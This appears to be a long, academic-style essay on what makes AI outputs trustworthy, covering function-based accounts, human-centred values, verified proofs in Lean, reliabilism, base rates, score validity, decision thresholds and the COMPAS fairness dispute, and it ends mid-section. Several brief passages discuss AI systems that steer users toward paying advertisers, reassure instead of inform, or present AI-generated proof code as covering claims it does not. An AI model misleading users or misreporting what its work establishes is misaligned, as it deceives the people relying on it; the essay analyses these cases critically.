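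Suppose someone thinks of an AI assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her tastes, but its developers built it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access to her. The assistant may be competent and do what its developers want, but her trust is unjustified because their interests conflict with hers. Manzini and colleagues contrast this with accidental misalignment, as when a medical assistant learns from a Reddit forum where amateurs discuss their illnesses and gives convincing but unsafe advice, though its developers may have wanted only to help. Simion and Kelp's account can explain why the medical assistant is untrustworthy, since it fails at its function, but the holiday assistant may be fulfilling its function when it steers customers to paying hotels.

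Users can rarely find out what an assistant's developers have optimised it to do. Manzini and colleagues therefore recommend evidence at three levels: the assistant's design, the developer's practices and oversight by third parties. They argue that good evaluations of the assistant alone would not be enough, partly because its developers cannot foresee every use. Manzini and colleagues describe such documentation as a signal of trustworthiness, not proof. They also point out that these assurances reduce the need for trust. For example, someone who knows that a regulator checks for paid placement no longer has to rely on the developer's good intentions.

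Manzini and colleagues agree with Ryan that AI lacks the motives it would need to betray anyone, but they think it still makes sense to speak of trusting it, because people are often uncertain what it will do. So they require human-centred values without requiring goodwill in the machine. But alignment with users covers only part of what "human-centred" can mean. An assistant that aggressively bought up concert tickets for its user could be fully aligned with her at the expense of everyone else in the queue. The patient on the ward doesn't use the score, so to protect him the account would have to extend alignment to people whom the output affects.

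### What a general-purpose model is for

Function-based accounts work best for a system with one obvious function. People often use ChatGPT to look up facts, but Carter argued in 2023 that its function was not to represent the world correctly. Its developers had optimised it for fluent conversation, which favoured fluency over accuracy when the two conflicted. If its function was fluent conversation, ChatGPT met its obligations even when it gave a fluent but false answer.

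Suppose the nurse describes the 71-year-old man to a general-purpose chatbot, and it replies that he is probably just tired. Whether the chatbot has failed in an obligation depends on which function one picks. The developer may say that it is meant to help with almost anything, while its training may have rewarded answers that people rated highly. Its function can also depend on what has kept it in business, and past success is supposed to prevail over design. If customers stay because the answers are accurate, then accuracy has become part of the function, but if they stay because the answers are reassuring, the chatbot fulfilled its function by reassuring the nurse.

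A chatbot that gives medical advice could be classed as a chatbot or as a medical adviser, and its obligations would differ accordingly. The cancer detector example avoided this difficulty because everyone knows what cancer detectors are for. Choi raises a related problem about artificial general intelligence, which might acquire new functions by interacting with its surroundings. Since nobody designed it for these functions and they have no history of success, on Simion and Kelp's account it would have no obligation to perform them well, no matter how many people had come to depend on it.

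The most practical answer is to set obligations separately for each use. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) proposes giving each system a "trustworthiness profile", a set of contracts that spell out what it must do to be trustworthy in its context. A contract for intensive care might require a detailed explanation of each prediction, while one for a spam filter would not. Ferrario (2026) uses this idea to interpret the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to reassess a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". Someone then has to decide whether the updated system is still the same one, and Ferrario would judge this by its function and profile together.

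If a hospital and a supplier agree that a model may summarise notes but not judge how ill a patient is, a nurse who asks it for that judgement can at least find out that nobody agreed to provide it. This approach is close to Hawley's view that trustworthiness depends on commitments, except that people make the commitments on the model's behalf. The agreement doesn't guarantee human-centred values, because it could suit the hospital and the supplier but leave patients worse off. The requirement for human-centred values would therefore also have to apply to the terms of the agreement, and arguably to who negotiates them.

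### Whether "human-centred" is too vague or too narrow

Several critics think "human-centred" is not much use as a condition for trustworthy AI because nobody can apply it. In *We're only human after all*, Ryan (2024) draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault's claim that the modern idea of "the human" is a recent invention to examine 20 articles that advocate human-centred AI. The articles tend to say that AI should put human values ahead of machine-centred ones. Ryan replies that hardly anyone defends machine-centred values, and that ranking some values as more human than others would require a settled account of human nature. People have often used such accounts to treat other cultures as primitive or other groups as less than human. Some of the articles also advocate merging people and AI into hybrids, which would make it even harder to say who counts as human.

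Guest raises a different objection in *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* (2025), arguing that all AI involves human thought, though its makers often hide this. People label the images, write the text and correct the mistakes. If human involvement is enough to make AI human-centred, then every system qualifies. It would be more informative to ask whether a system enhances people's thinking, replaces it, or pushes them out of work they found rewarding.

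Other critics accept the aim but think that the usual picture of the human is too narrow. *Making sense of the human in human-centered AI* (2025) finds that the literature tends to be universalist and individualist, and draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt to argue that it neglects political life. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) uses African relational ethics, which treats trust as a moral relationship that people build over time. The paper objects to reducing trust to legality, robustness and technical reliability. On the ward, this might mean asking whether patients and nurses had any part in deciding how the hospital would use the score, since a system could serve each patient's interests fairly well without anyone having consulted them.

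The best reply to the charge of vagueness is to say which people, and which of their interests, rights or decisions, are at stake. Critics of the credit score don't need a theory of human nature to object that 40% of minority applicants get a wrong prediction. Ryan's objection is a good one against anyone who claims that certain values are more human than others, but it has less force against the claim that a lender should not be wrong about one group eight times as often as about everyone else. Being specific also answers Guest, because a system can depend on human labour and still serve the labourers badly. *A plea for inhuman-centred AI* likewise keeps the term and tries to enrich it, drawing on the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard to add vulnerability and the need for social recognition.

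This reply works less well against the charge of narrowness. Ryan cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in which only five mentioned sentient creatures, the planet or the environment, mostly for their value to people. Software that helped a poultry farm pack in more hens could serve the farmer and the shoppers, respect everyone's legal rights and leave every decision to the farmer, so it would be human-centred on all three readings. One could widen the values condition to include animals, but hens do not rely on the software's outputs, and the farmer's trust in it may be well placed. Here it seems more natural to say, as Kelp and Simion do about the recommender, that the objection is to using the system and not to its trustworthiness.

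## Arguments over whether the assumptions must be true

Simion and Kelp deny that a trustworthy system must serve human values, but hardly anyone says that it can rest on false assumptions. The requirement that assumptions be true can still be challenged, because some systems have excellent records although nobody knows what they assume, and some very useful models contain statements their makers know to be untrue.

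### Program, model and world

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, indicated that many Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The people who hurriedly conferred about the warning did not believe it, because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up its own signal reflected from the rising moon, which the designers had not anticipated.

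The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith opened *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) with this false alarm. The American military was then spending millions of dollars on "program verification", which aims to prove mathematically that software is correct. Smith concluded that such a proof would not have prevented the alarm.

The argument distinguishes between a program, a model and the world. Anyone who builds a computer system has to simplify the world first. Software that calculates drug doses, for example, might represent a patient only by weight, age and sex. This simplified version is the model, and programmers write the program in its terms. To prove the program correct, they write a specification of what it should achieve, in the same terms, and show that anything that follows the program satisfies the specification. Such a proof covers the link between the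 program and the model but not the link between the model and the world, which is where Smith thought systems commonly fail. Smith wanted computer scientists to call these results proofs of "relative consistency" instead of proofs of correctness.

Even a very simple specification can fail to capture what its author wanted. Suppose the specification requires a program to return two numbers whose product is C, and someone proves that their program meets it. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the program is useless because the author forgot to rule out 1. If the author then rules out 1, the program could return −1 and −14.

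Specifying something that has to work among people and objects is much harder. Smith imagines a buyer who orders a refrigerator by temperature, power consumption, cost and volume. Nothing in the order excludes a refrigerator that flings out projectiles when the door opens. The order also doesn't define fair use, so a customer who put a plugged-in toaster inside could complain that the temperature was wrong. Contracts between people work because both sides fill such gaps with common sense.

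At Thule, the software may have handled the echo from the moon just as its designers intended. Their model treated such an echo as a sign of missiles. A proof would have covered only the software and the model, neither of which included the moon. Similarly, a proof that the ward's software correctly calculates its score from a breathing rate would not show that anyone had counted the patient's breaths.

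Simulation does not solve the problem, because engineers build simulations from the same kind of model. Smith observed that people usually accept software because it has worked well for a long time where they need it. Nobody could get that experience with a system for defending against nuclear attack.

Smith's conclusion about truth is more modest than the Thule story suggests. Every model must leave things out, because one that included everything would be too complicated to use. So Smith faulted the warning system for departing from the world in a way that mattered, not merely for departing from it. This argument shows that a proof about the software cannot establish the assumptions that matter, but it does not show that everything in a model must be true.

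### Computer-checked proofs

Smith thought the link between model and world caused relatively little trouble in mathematics, because mathematics is itself about abstract structures. In 2026, AI systems produced many proofs too long for people to read, and mathematicians relied on Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to verify them. If the checker accepts a proof, the formal statement being proved follows from the axioms and definitions, but people still have to judge whether that statement matches what they meant.

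Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses a type of number that includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A formal statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because it can be proved, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

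In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI said only that the code went with the papers. A reader who took the presence of Lean code to mean that the main result had passed the checker would be relying on a false assumption, even if all the code was correct.

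Checking a statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. To know that the formal statement is the right one, somebody would have to check about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He wrote that by far the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is reasonable evidence, presumably because an error in the definitions would likely make such a delicate theorem false.

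The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November 2026 was much longer but easier to interpret. It runs to roughly 17 million lines of Lean, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. But the statement fits on one line and was already in Lean's standard library, so Alpöge did not write it. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta* reports that dozens of people compiled the proof and got the same file. How much people have to check by eye depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof.

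A written proof may also differ from the Lean proof that accompanies it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a bad argument for a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version of the argument. The argument wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 when x is 0, although the expression equals 1. The chatbot returned a correct proof with the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Lean's acceptance therefore did not show that the original argument was correct.

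Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. One estimate in the paper requires control over four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorems require five. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. OpenAI responded that its models might have found two distinct proofs, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Mathematicians can therefore rely on Lean to know whether the theorem is true, but they have to check any estimate from the paper separately before reusing it.

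The same gap can arise from a single word. OpenAI said it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, and described this as part of another prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the problem's official description specifically excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI established, unless the proof also shows further properties of the theory. Lean cannot settle this dispute because it is about what the problem's authors meant by "existence".

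The checker also relies on assumptions. In 2026, people using AI found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes building a new checker that comes with its own formal proof, and recommends running several independent checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. These measures make checking mistakes very unlikely, but they don't address mistakes in the statement being proved.

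### Transparency and reliability

Outside mathematics, people rarely have even a formal statement to inspect. A common demand is for transparency, which would let people see how a system produced its output. They might then spot a false assumption before it causes harm.

Durán and Pozzi give the example of a system that classified a 23-year-old man as having a low income, although he had made $14,000 in capital gains. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 fell into that category. A tool that measures each input's influence showed that the result came mainly from his marital status, relationship and education, not from his ethnicity or his birth in Vietnam. Knowing this, someone can ask whether being single is good evidence of a low income in a person with large capital gains.

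Durán and Pozzi object that such explanations usually come from a second program, which might misrepresent the first. Checking the second program would require a third, and so on. They also note that an accurate explanation may not give a reason to believe the output. For example, software might show that it classified a mole as a melanoma because the mole was asymmetrical and more than 6 mm across, but the classification could still be wrong.

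Computational reliabilism holds that people can have good reason to believe an output because the process behind it reliably gives correct results, even if nobody can inspect that process. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed it for computer simulations in 2018, and Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied it to medicine. In their hypothetical example, software calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may believe that a dose is right because the software reliably gets doses right, much as doctors use MRI scanners they could not fully explain. A reliable process is more likely to give a trustworthy next result than an unreliable process that has been lucky so far.

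The evidence for reliability comes in several forms. Durán and Formanek listed four:

- tests against known solutions and experimental data
- checks on whether a result survives changes to the model
- a history of successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

Later versions sort the evidence into technical performance, fit with established science, and acceptance after debate among scientists and others. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) compares this to the microscope. People believe what they see through it because its makers used the laws of optics, users know what to look for, and other scientists can accept or reject what they report.

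The argument about endless explanations is weaker than it looks because the same regress applies to reliabilism. Any evidence of reliability also comes from a procedure that could be faulty, such as a badly designed trial. In practice, both sides stop checking when further checks no longer seem worth the effort. Durán and Jongsma accept transparency as one sign of reliability among others. The remaining disagreement is about whether people may rely on a system without it, and the reliabilists seem right that they may. A chemotherapy program that had done well in good trials would deserve more confidence than a fully transparent one that nobody had tested.

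Reliabilism has problems too. A system that is usually right still counts as reliable when it tells a cancer patient that she is healthy. People also tend to have only a few of the relevant kinds of evidence, and those few can influence the verdict too much. Durán and Pozzi call this the "tyranny of the few". Reliability doesn't always settle whom to believe, either. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that comparing a doctor with a system at different levels of detail can give different answers. If the system is right more often about patients in general, but the doctor is right more often about patients over 80, an 83-year-old woman could find a reliabilist argument for believing either.

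### What a track record assumes

A simple calculation shows that a system's record of being right is informative only under certain conditions. The truth of its assumptions may therefore still matter, even if the system has been right often.

Suppose a test detects 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who do not (its specificity). A hospital clinic uses it on 1,000 people, 20% of whom have the disease. A screening programme uses the same test on 1,000 members of the public, 2% of whom have the disease.

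| | Clinic (20% ill) | Screening (2% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 200 | 20 |
| Ill people who test positive | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy people who test positive | 80 | 98 |
| Positive results that are right | 180 of 260 (69%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |
| All results that are right | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

In general, if a proportion *p* of the people tested are ill, the chance that a positive result is right is

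sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

The test's overall accuracy is 90% in both places. But a doctor who learned at the clinic that a positive result is usually right would be wrong about five times in six when she trusted a positive result at the screening programme. Her experience was sound evidence about positive results only on the assumption that the disease would stay equally common. The calculation also favours the test by assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they may not if people at a screening programme have milder disease that is harder to detect.

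Computational reliabilists can accommodate this. Durán says that reliability is a propensity to give true outputs, not merely a track record, although *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes their approach as frequentist, which suggests counting past successes. He adopts a definition on which a reliable instrument would usually do well over "an appropriate range of cases". *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) likewise takes the evidence to bear on reliability in the context where the process runs, and allows that new evidence can defeat it. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. These qualifications are sensible, but they reintroduce assumptions, because someone has to decide which cases are in the appropriate range and whether the current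 case is one of them.

A long record is also poor evidence about rare events. Suppose a warning system runs for 1,000 days without a false alarm. If the true rate were three false alarms per 1,000 days, or about one a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. This uncertainty matters far more for a system that might start a nuclear war than for a spam filter.

Durán's example of a misleading track record is a system that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, roughly 1,120 of which showed people without convictions, and reported that the system was right about 95% of the time. To check whether it had merely memorised the photographs, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and accuracy fell to 48%. So there probably was some real difference between the two sets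 of pictures, but it need not have had anything to do with criminality. Durán argues that facial traits alone cannot justify believing that someone is a criminal, however accurate the classifier is, and compares the case to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well but was wrong about how they move.

Durán seems right to reject Wu and Zhang's face classifier, but his reason for doing so changes what reliabilism means. If good results were enough, there would have been a strong case for the classifier. Durán rejects it because it does not fit what else people know, which is a judgement about whether its assumptions are true. In the most defensible version of reliabilism, the truth of assumptions still matters, but people can rely on a system without being able to name each assumption, provided they have good reason to think that nothing important has changed and that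 the results are about what they seem to be about.

### Useful falsehoods

The most serious objection to the assumptions condition also comes from Ptolemy's astronomy. Sailors who navigate by the stars still calculate as if the stars were fixed to a sphere that turns around the Earth, and they find their way even though they know this is false. Engineers treat materials as continuous although they consist of atoms, and a town map treats the ground as flat. If trustworthy outputs required assumptions that were true in every respect, none of these calculations or maps would be trustworthy.

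The philosopher of science Wendy Parker argues that a model should be judged by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. A climate model might be adequate for estimating how much the planet will warm by 2100 but inadequate for predicting rainfall in one valley. She holds that adequacy depends on who uses the model, how and in what circumstances, as well as on how closely the model resembles its subject. Durán takes a similar view of truth in *Beyond transparency*, where calling an output true means that it is good enough for the purposes at hand.

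The definition of a system assumption already allows for this. The sailor takes her result to mean that her ship is within a mile or so of a certain point. That can be true even though the turning sphere does not exist, so the sphere is not an assumption that must hold for her result to mean what she thinks it does. The error, however, must be small enough. The assumptions condition therefore still holds, but only relative to what somebody wants the output for.

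Whoever decides what a score is used for also determines which assumptions must be true. Suppose a hospital with 200 patients adds up their ward scores to decide how many intensive care nurses to roster. The scores predict 12 emergencies, and there are usually about 12. Even if the scores are too high for half the patients and too low for the others, they are adequate for the roster because the errors cancel out. But assuming that errors average out is not enough when deciding whether to send a doctor to a 71-year-old man whose score is too low. That decision requires an assumption about his own readings.

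How much error is tolerable also depends on what people care about. Durán and Jongsma describe software that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once for safety, while others would wait for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects. A false alarm does more harm when doctors treat at once, so the first group might not accept a false-alarm rate that is acceptable to the second. The formal results on thresholds make this trade-off exact.

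Purposes can also change as they pass from one person to another. Smith imagines a public that wants peace. The president takes this to require a strong defence, the defence department takes that to require nuclear weapons, and the weapons designers ask for systems to monitor radar signals. At the end of the chain, a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four. The program may do everything the technician was asked to make it do. Smith asks whose intention should determine whether it is correct, a question that engineering cannot answer.

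The first condition thus depends on a choice that belongs with the second. This dependence is limited, because adequacy requires some purpose but not necessarily a human-centred one. YouTube's recommender, for example, could be adequate for keeping people watching. Naming a purpose also doesn't make a model adequate for it. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts by spreading people's yearly income evenly over fortnights, used a method that might work for estimating averages but not for finding what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

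The definition partly protects users from other people's purposes, because it refers to what users take the output to mean. If a score is adequate only for planning rosters and the nurse reads it as a statement about one man, she is relying on a false assumption. This doesn't protect the man, because he never sees the score. The hospital could be open about the score's limits and still treat him badly, just as a lender could publish its error rates for each group and still treat applicants badly. Only the values condition gives grounds for objecting to such treatment.

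### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

When Smith was writing, programmers had to give the computer an explicit description of their model. In principle, somebody could have read the warning system's rules and asked whether they accounted for the moon. A system that learns from examples has no such list of rules to read, so its developers may discover an assumption only when it proves false.

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published an example in which an image classifier labelled a photograph of a panda a gibbon, with 99% confidence, after they had altered it too slightly for people to notice. No engineer had written a false rule about pandas. The philosopher Paul Humphreys uses errors of this kind against reliabilism. If a man who almost always recognises cubes occasionally called one a hippopotamus, people would doubt his grasp of cubes more than his error rate alone would justify.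 This is a good objection, because the odd mistake suggests that he was never recognising cubes in the way they thought. A reliabilist could reply that strange errors are evidence about how far a record will extend to new cases, but that reply requires someone to examine the kinds of errors as well as count them.

Language models make the problem harder because each question can bring in its own assumptions. Suppose a parent asks one for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, and it gives the correct figure for an adult. If the dose is for a child, the answer rests on a false assumption that neither the developer nor the parent stated. It is also unclear which record of past errors would be relevant, because the model might have one error rate for medical questions, another for dose questions, and a third for dose questions that omit the patient's age.

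Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, ask when a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output. They treat accuracy as necessary but not sufficient, and add three conditions. "Epistemic humility" requires the system to make clear its limits, and what to do about them, when someone is deciding whether to rely on it. "Epistemic access" requires that users can find out what evidence supports a claim and what assumptions or omissions shape it, and that they can challenge the claim. "Resistance to epistemic injustice" requires the system to treat users and affected communities as people with relevant knowledge.

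On this account, humility is separate from accuracy. A system can overstate its certainty in a correct answer, or properly warn that a wrong answer needs checking. In the painkiller example, the model could ask how old the patient is, or say that the figure is for adults. Either would let the parent check an assumption that had been hidden. This is more practical than asking developers to list every assumption in advance, but it works only when the system can tell that something is missing. The designers at Thule could not have programmed a warning about the moon, because they had not thought of it.

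Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, are closer to the reliabilists. They consider AI agents that pursue knowledge with little supervision and shape what other people believe. They hold that such an agent's outputs can be justified if it reliably tracks the truth, even if it does not understand it. But they also want people to be able to test the agent's claims, and its goals to fit human goals such as knowledge and understanding. An agent that gave only true answers, but chose them to keep its users from asking awkward questions, would fail this last requirement even though it would satisfy a simple reliabilist.

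Both accounts include something like human-centred values among the conditions for believing an output. Karnatak and colleagues' condition on injustice clearly bears on truth as well as ethics, even if some of this looks like ethics added to a theory of knowledge. Software that gives little weight to what patients say about their own pain may wrong them, and it also discards some of the best evidence that its assumptions about them are false.

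## Formal results on values inside scores and thresholds

More data can settle many assumptions about a score. A hospital can count how many patients who score 6 get dangerously worse, or check whether the score works as well for people over 80 as for younger ones. But no number of patient records can show what a score ought to measure or which mistakes matter more. Results from measurement theory and statistics show fairly precisely where assumptions about these questions enter, and sometimes how much difference they make.

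### Whether a score measures what its name says

Nobody can directly observe how effective a teacher is or how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Social scientists call such qualities constructs, and estimate them from what they can observe, such as test results and arrests. Construct validity is the extent to which the estimate measures the construct it is named after. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many of the harms people blame on unfair software come from a mismatch between the estimate and the construct, which developers overlook because they treat the two as the same.

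Even measuring height takes assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach write each measurement as the true height plus an error. If the errors are random and centred on zero, the average of many measurements approaches the truth. But if the heights come from dating profiles, men exaggerate more often than women and by more, and averaging does not remove that. Anyone with a tape measure could discover the problem. There is no tape measure for teacher effectiveness, so people have to look for indirect evidence. Jacobs and Wallach sort this evidence under seven headings, which on the ward would raise these questions:

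- Face validity: do the scores look plausible to experienced staff?
- Content validity: does the score cover everything that belongs to getting dangerously worse, and nothing else?
- Convergent validity: does it agree with established measures of the same thing?
- Discriminant validity: does it also track something it should not, such as the number of free beds?
- Predictive validity: does it predict related facts that the developers did not build into it, such as how long patients stay?
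- Hypothesis validity: does it bear out what doctors already believe about deterioration?
- Consequential validity: what happens when the hospital uses it, and is that acceptable?

Some American school districts infer how good teachers are from changes in their pupils' test results. One model used for this gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Another teacher, Sarah Wysocki, got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents.

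Agreement between measures is weaker evidence when they share a proxy. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. It would probably agree with other scores that rely on arrests, but they would all miss crimes that led to no arrest and count arrests of innocent people. Collecting more arrest records would not correct these errors. A proxy can also fail for one group in particular. An American health score used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their need, but some patients cost less only because they had less access to care.

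Content validity depends on deciding, before looking at any data, what a score is meant to measure. Suppose a frail patient has asked not to go to intensive care and is now dying as he and his doctors expected. The hospital has to decide whether he is "getting dangerously worse" in the sense the score is meant to capture. Records can show how often doctors would disagree about him, but not which of them the hospital should follow. Jacobs and Wallach accept that some constructs have several conflicting meanings, and ask developers to say which one they are measuring.

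Consequential validity is the most debatable item on the list. Jacobs and Wallach follow the psychologist Samuel Messick in treating the consequences of using a measurement as part of its validity. This seems to confuse whether a measurement is accurate with whether its use is acceptable. A thermometer would be no less accurate if a hospital used it to turn away feverish patients, and the objection to doing so belongs under the values condition. But using a measurement can also make it less accurate. When schools use test results to decide which teachers to keep, teachers start teaching to the test, and the results become a worse proxy for good teaching.

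### Where to set the threshold

Even if the ward's score is valid and its percentages are right, the hospital has to decide how high a score must be before the intensive care team comes.

Let *p* be the chance that a patient will get dangerously worse. Let *F* be the harm of a false alarm, meaning how much worse it is to send the team to a patient who would have been fine than to leave him alone. Let *M* be the harm of a miss, meaning how much worse it is to leave alone a patient who is getting dangerously worse than to send the team. Both *F* and *M* include suffering and lost time as well as money.

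If the team comes, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*, because the visit is wasted only if the patient would have been fine. If the team stays away, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Sending the team is better when

(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the team should visit any patient whose risk is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A patient with a 30% risk therefore gets a visit in the first case but not the second, even though the prediction is the same. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the rule for classifiers in general and points out that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly block a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

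The formula can also be used in reverse. A threshold of *t* implies that a miss is (1 − *t*) ÷ *t* times as bad as a false alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* uses this to interpret patients' choices: a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The ward's threshold of 30 implies that missing a failing patient is only about 2.3 times as bad as a wasted visit. To justify visiting the 71-year-old man who scored 6, a miss would have to be nearly 16 times as bad. He might well think it is. The hospital could reply that a wasted visit takes the team away from somebody sicker, so *F* is higher than it seems to him.

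People who leave the software on its default setting are still making this choice. Elkan notes that standard learning methods are designed to maximize accuracy, which amounts to using a 50% threshold and so treating both mistakes as equally bad.

The choice of threshold can greatly change a system's results. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* compares two ways of choosing a threshold for AI services that read mammograms. For one version of one service, the two methods gave thresholds of 0.79 and 0.35. At 0.79, the service detected 72% of cancers and cleared 84% of women without cancer. At 0.35, it detected 91% and cleared 48%, and its overall accuracy fell from 84% to 50%. If 5 women in every 1,000 had cancer, the lower threshold would find roughly one more cancer per 1,000 women and cause about 360 more false alarms. Someone has to judge whether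 finding that cancer justifies the extra false alarms, and the accuracy figures don't settle this.

Counting patients is enough to estimate the base rate, which is the proportion of people who have the condition, but not the cost ratio, which is how many wasted visits are as bad as one death. Elkan also gives a formula for correcting a probability when the base rate changes, as it did between the clinic and the screening programme. The formula needs only the two base rates and the assumption that nothing else has changed.

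### Whether reporting a probability avoids the choice

Philosophers had made a similar argument about science in general long before anyone applied it to software. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, scientists who accept one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The claim that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison should require more evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

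Douglas, in *Values in Science*, adds that scientists have a particular duty to think about such mistakes because other people act on what they say. A new treatment for a deadly disease with no existing remedy may need less evidence than one for a mild disease that doctors can already treat.

In the best-known reply, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argues that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can assign probabilities and leave others to choose what to do. The ward's software appears to work this way. It reports 30%, and two hospitals with different priorities can act on that number differently. Elkan similarly recommends that engineers estimate probabilities from the data as they stand and bring in the costs afterwards.

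Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%. This argument is not very convincing, because the scientist could report a range, or say how much data the estimate rests on, and each such step makes the result depend less on the scientist's own values.

Douglas's stronger argument is that inductive risk arises earlier, when scientists decide how to classify ambiguous data. To train the ward's software, someone had to label which past patients had got dangerously worse. Suppose one of them collapsed, recovered within minutes and never left the ward. Developers who are more worried about misses will tend to label him as having got dangerously worse, and the software will then give higher scores to patients like him. That choice already affects the score when the software reports 30%, so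 a hospital can't remove it by moving the threshold.

A modified form of Jeffrey's reply can still hold if the developers publish their definition along with the probability. The 30% is then the chance of an event whose definition anybody can look up. Developers make too many small choices to report them all, but they could report the ones that change the scores most.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a prediction challenge whose results suggested that people's life outcomes are only weakly predictable. If that conclusion is wrong, governments may give up on policies that would have helped people, while the opposite mistake could lead them to trust algorithms too much. Researchers should therefore be careful about announcing such a conclusion, but it does not follow that their values should change the figures they report.

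Philosophers seem to have become less attached to the ideal of value-free science since about 2000, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). Gabbrielle Johnson has extended the case against this ideal to machine learning, pointing out that software for recognising human shapes can be allowed more mistakes if it switches on an office light than if it steers a car. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg thinks some of the wider arguments against value-free machine learning are hasty, because engineers often have good reasons for their methods that concern only learning from data. Sterkenburg still agrees that putting those methods into practice inevitably brings in other values. This seems about right, and we can still ask how much those values changed any particular number.

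### When groups have different base rates

The threshold formula treats everyone with the same score alike, but error rates can still differ greatly between groups. This led to a dispute about COMPAS in 2016. The news organisation ProPublica correctly reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups.

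Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. Four quantities matter for each group:

- the base rate *p*, the proportion who reoffend
- the predictive value *V*, the proportion of people rated high-risk who reoffend
- the miss rate *m*, the proportion of reoffenders rated low-risk
- the false positive rate, the proportion of non-reoffenders rated high-risk

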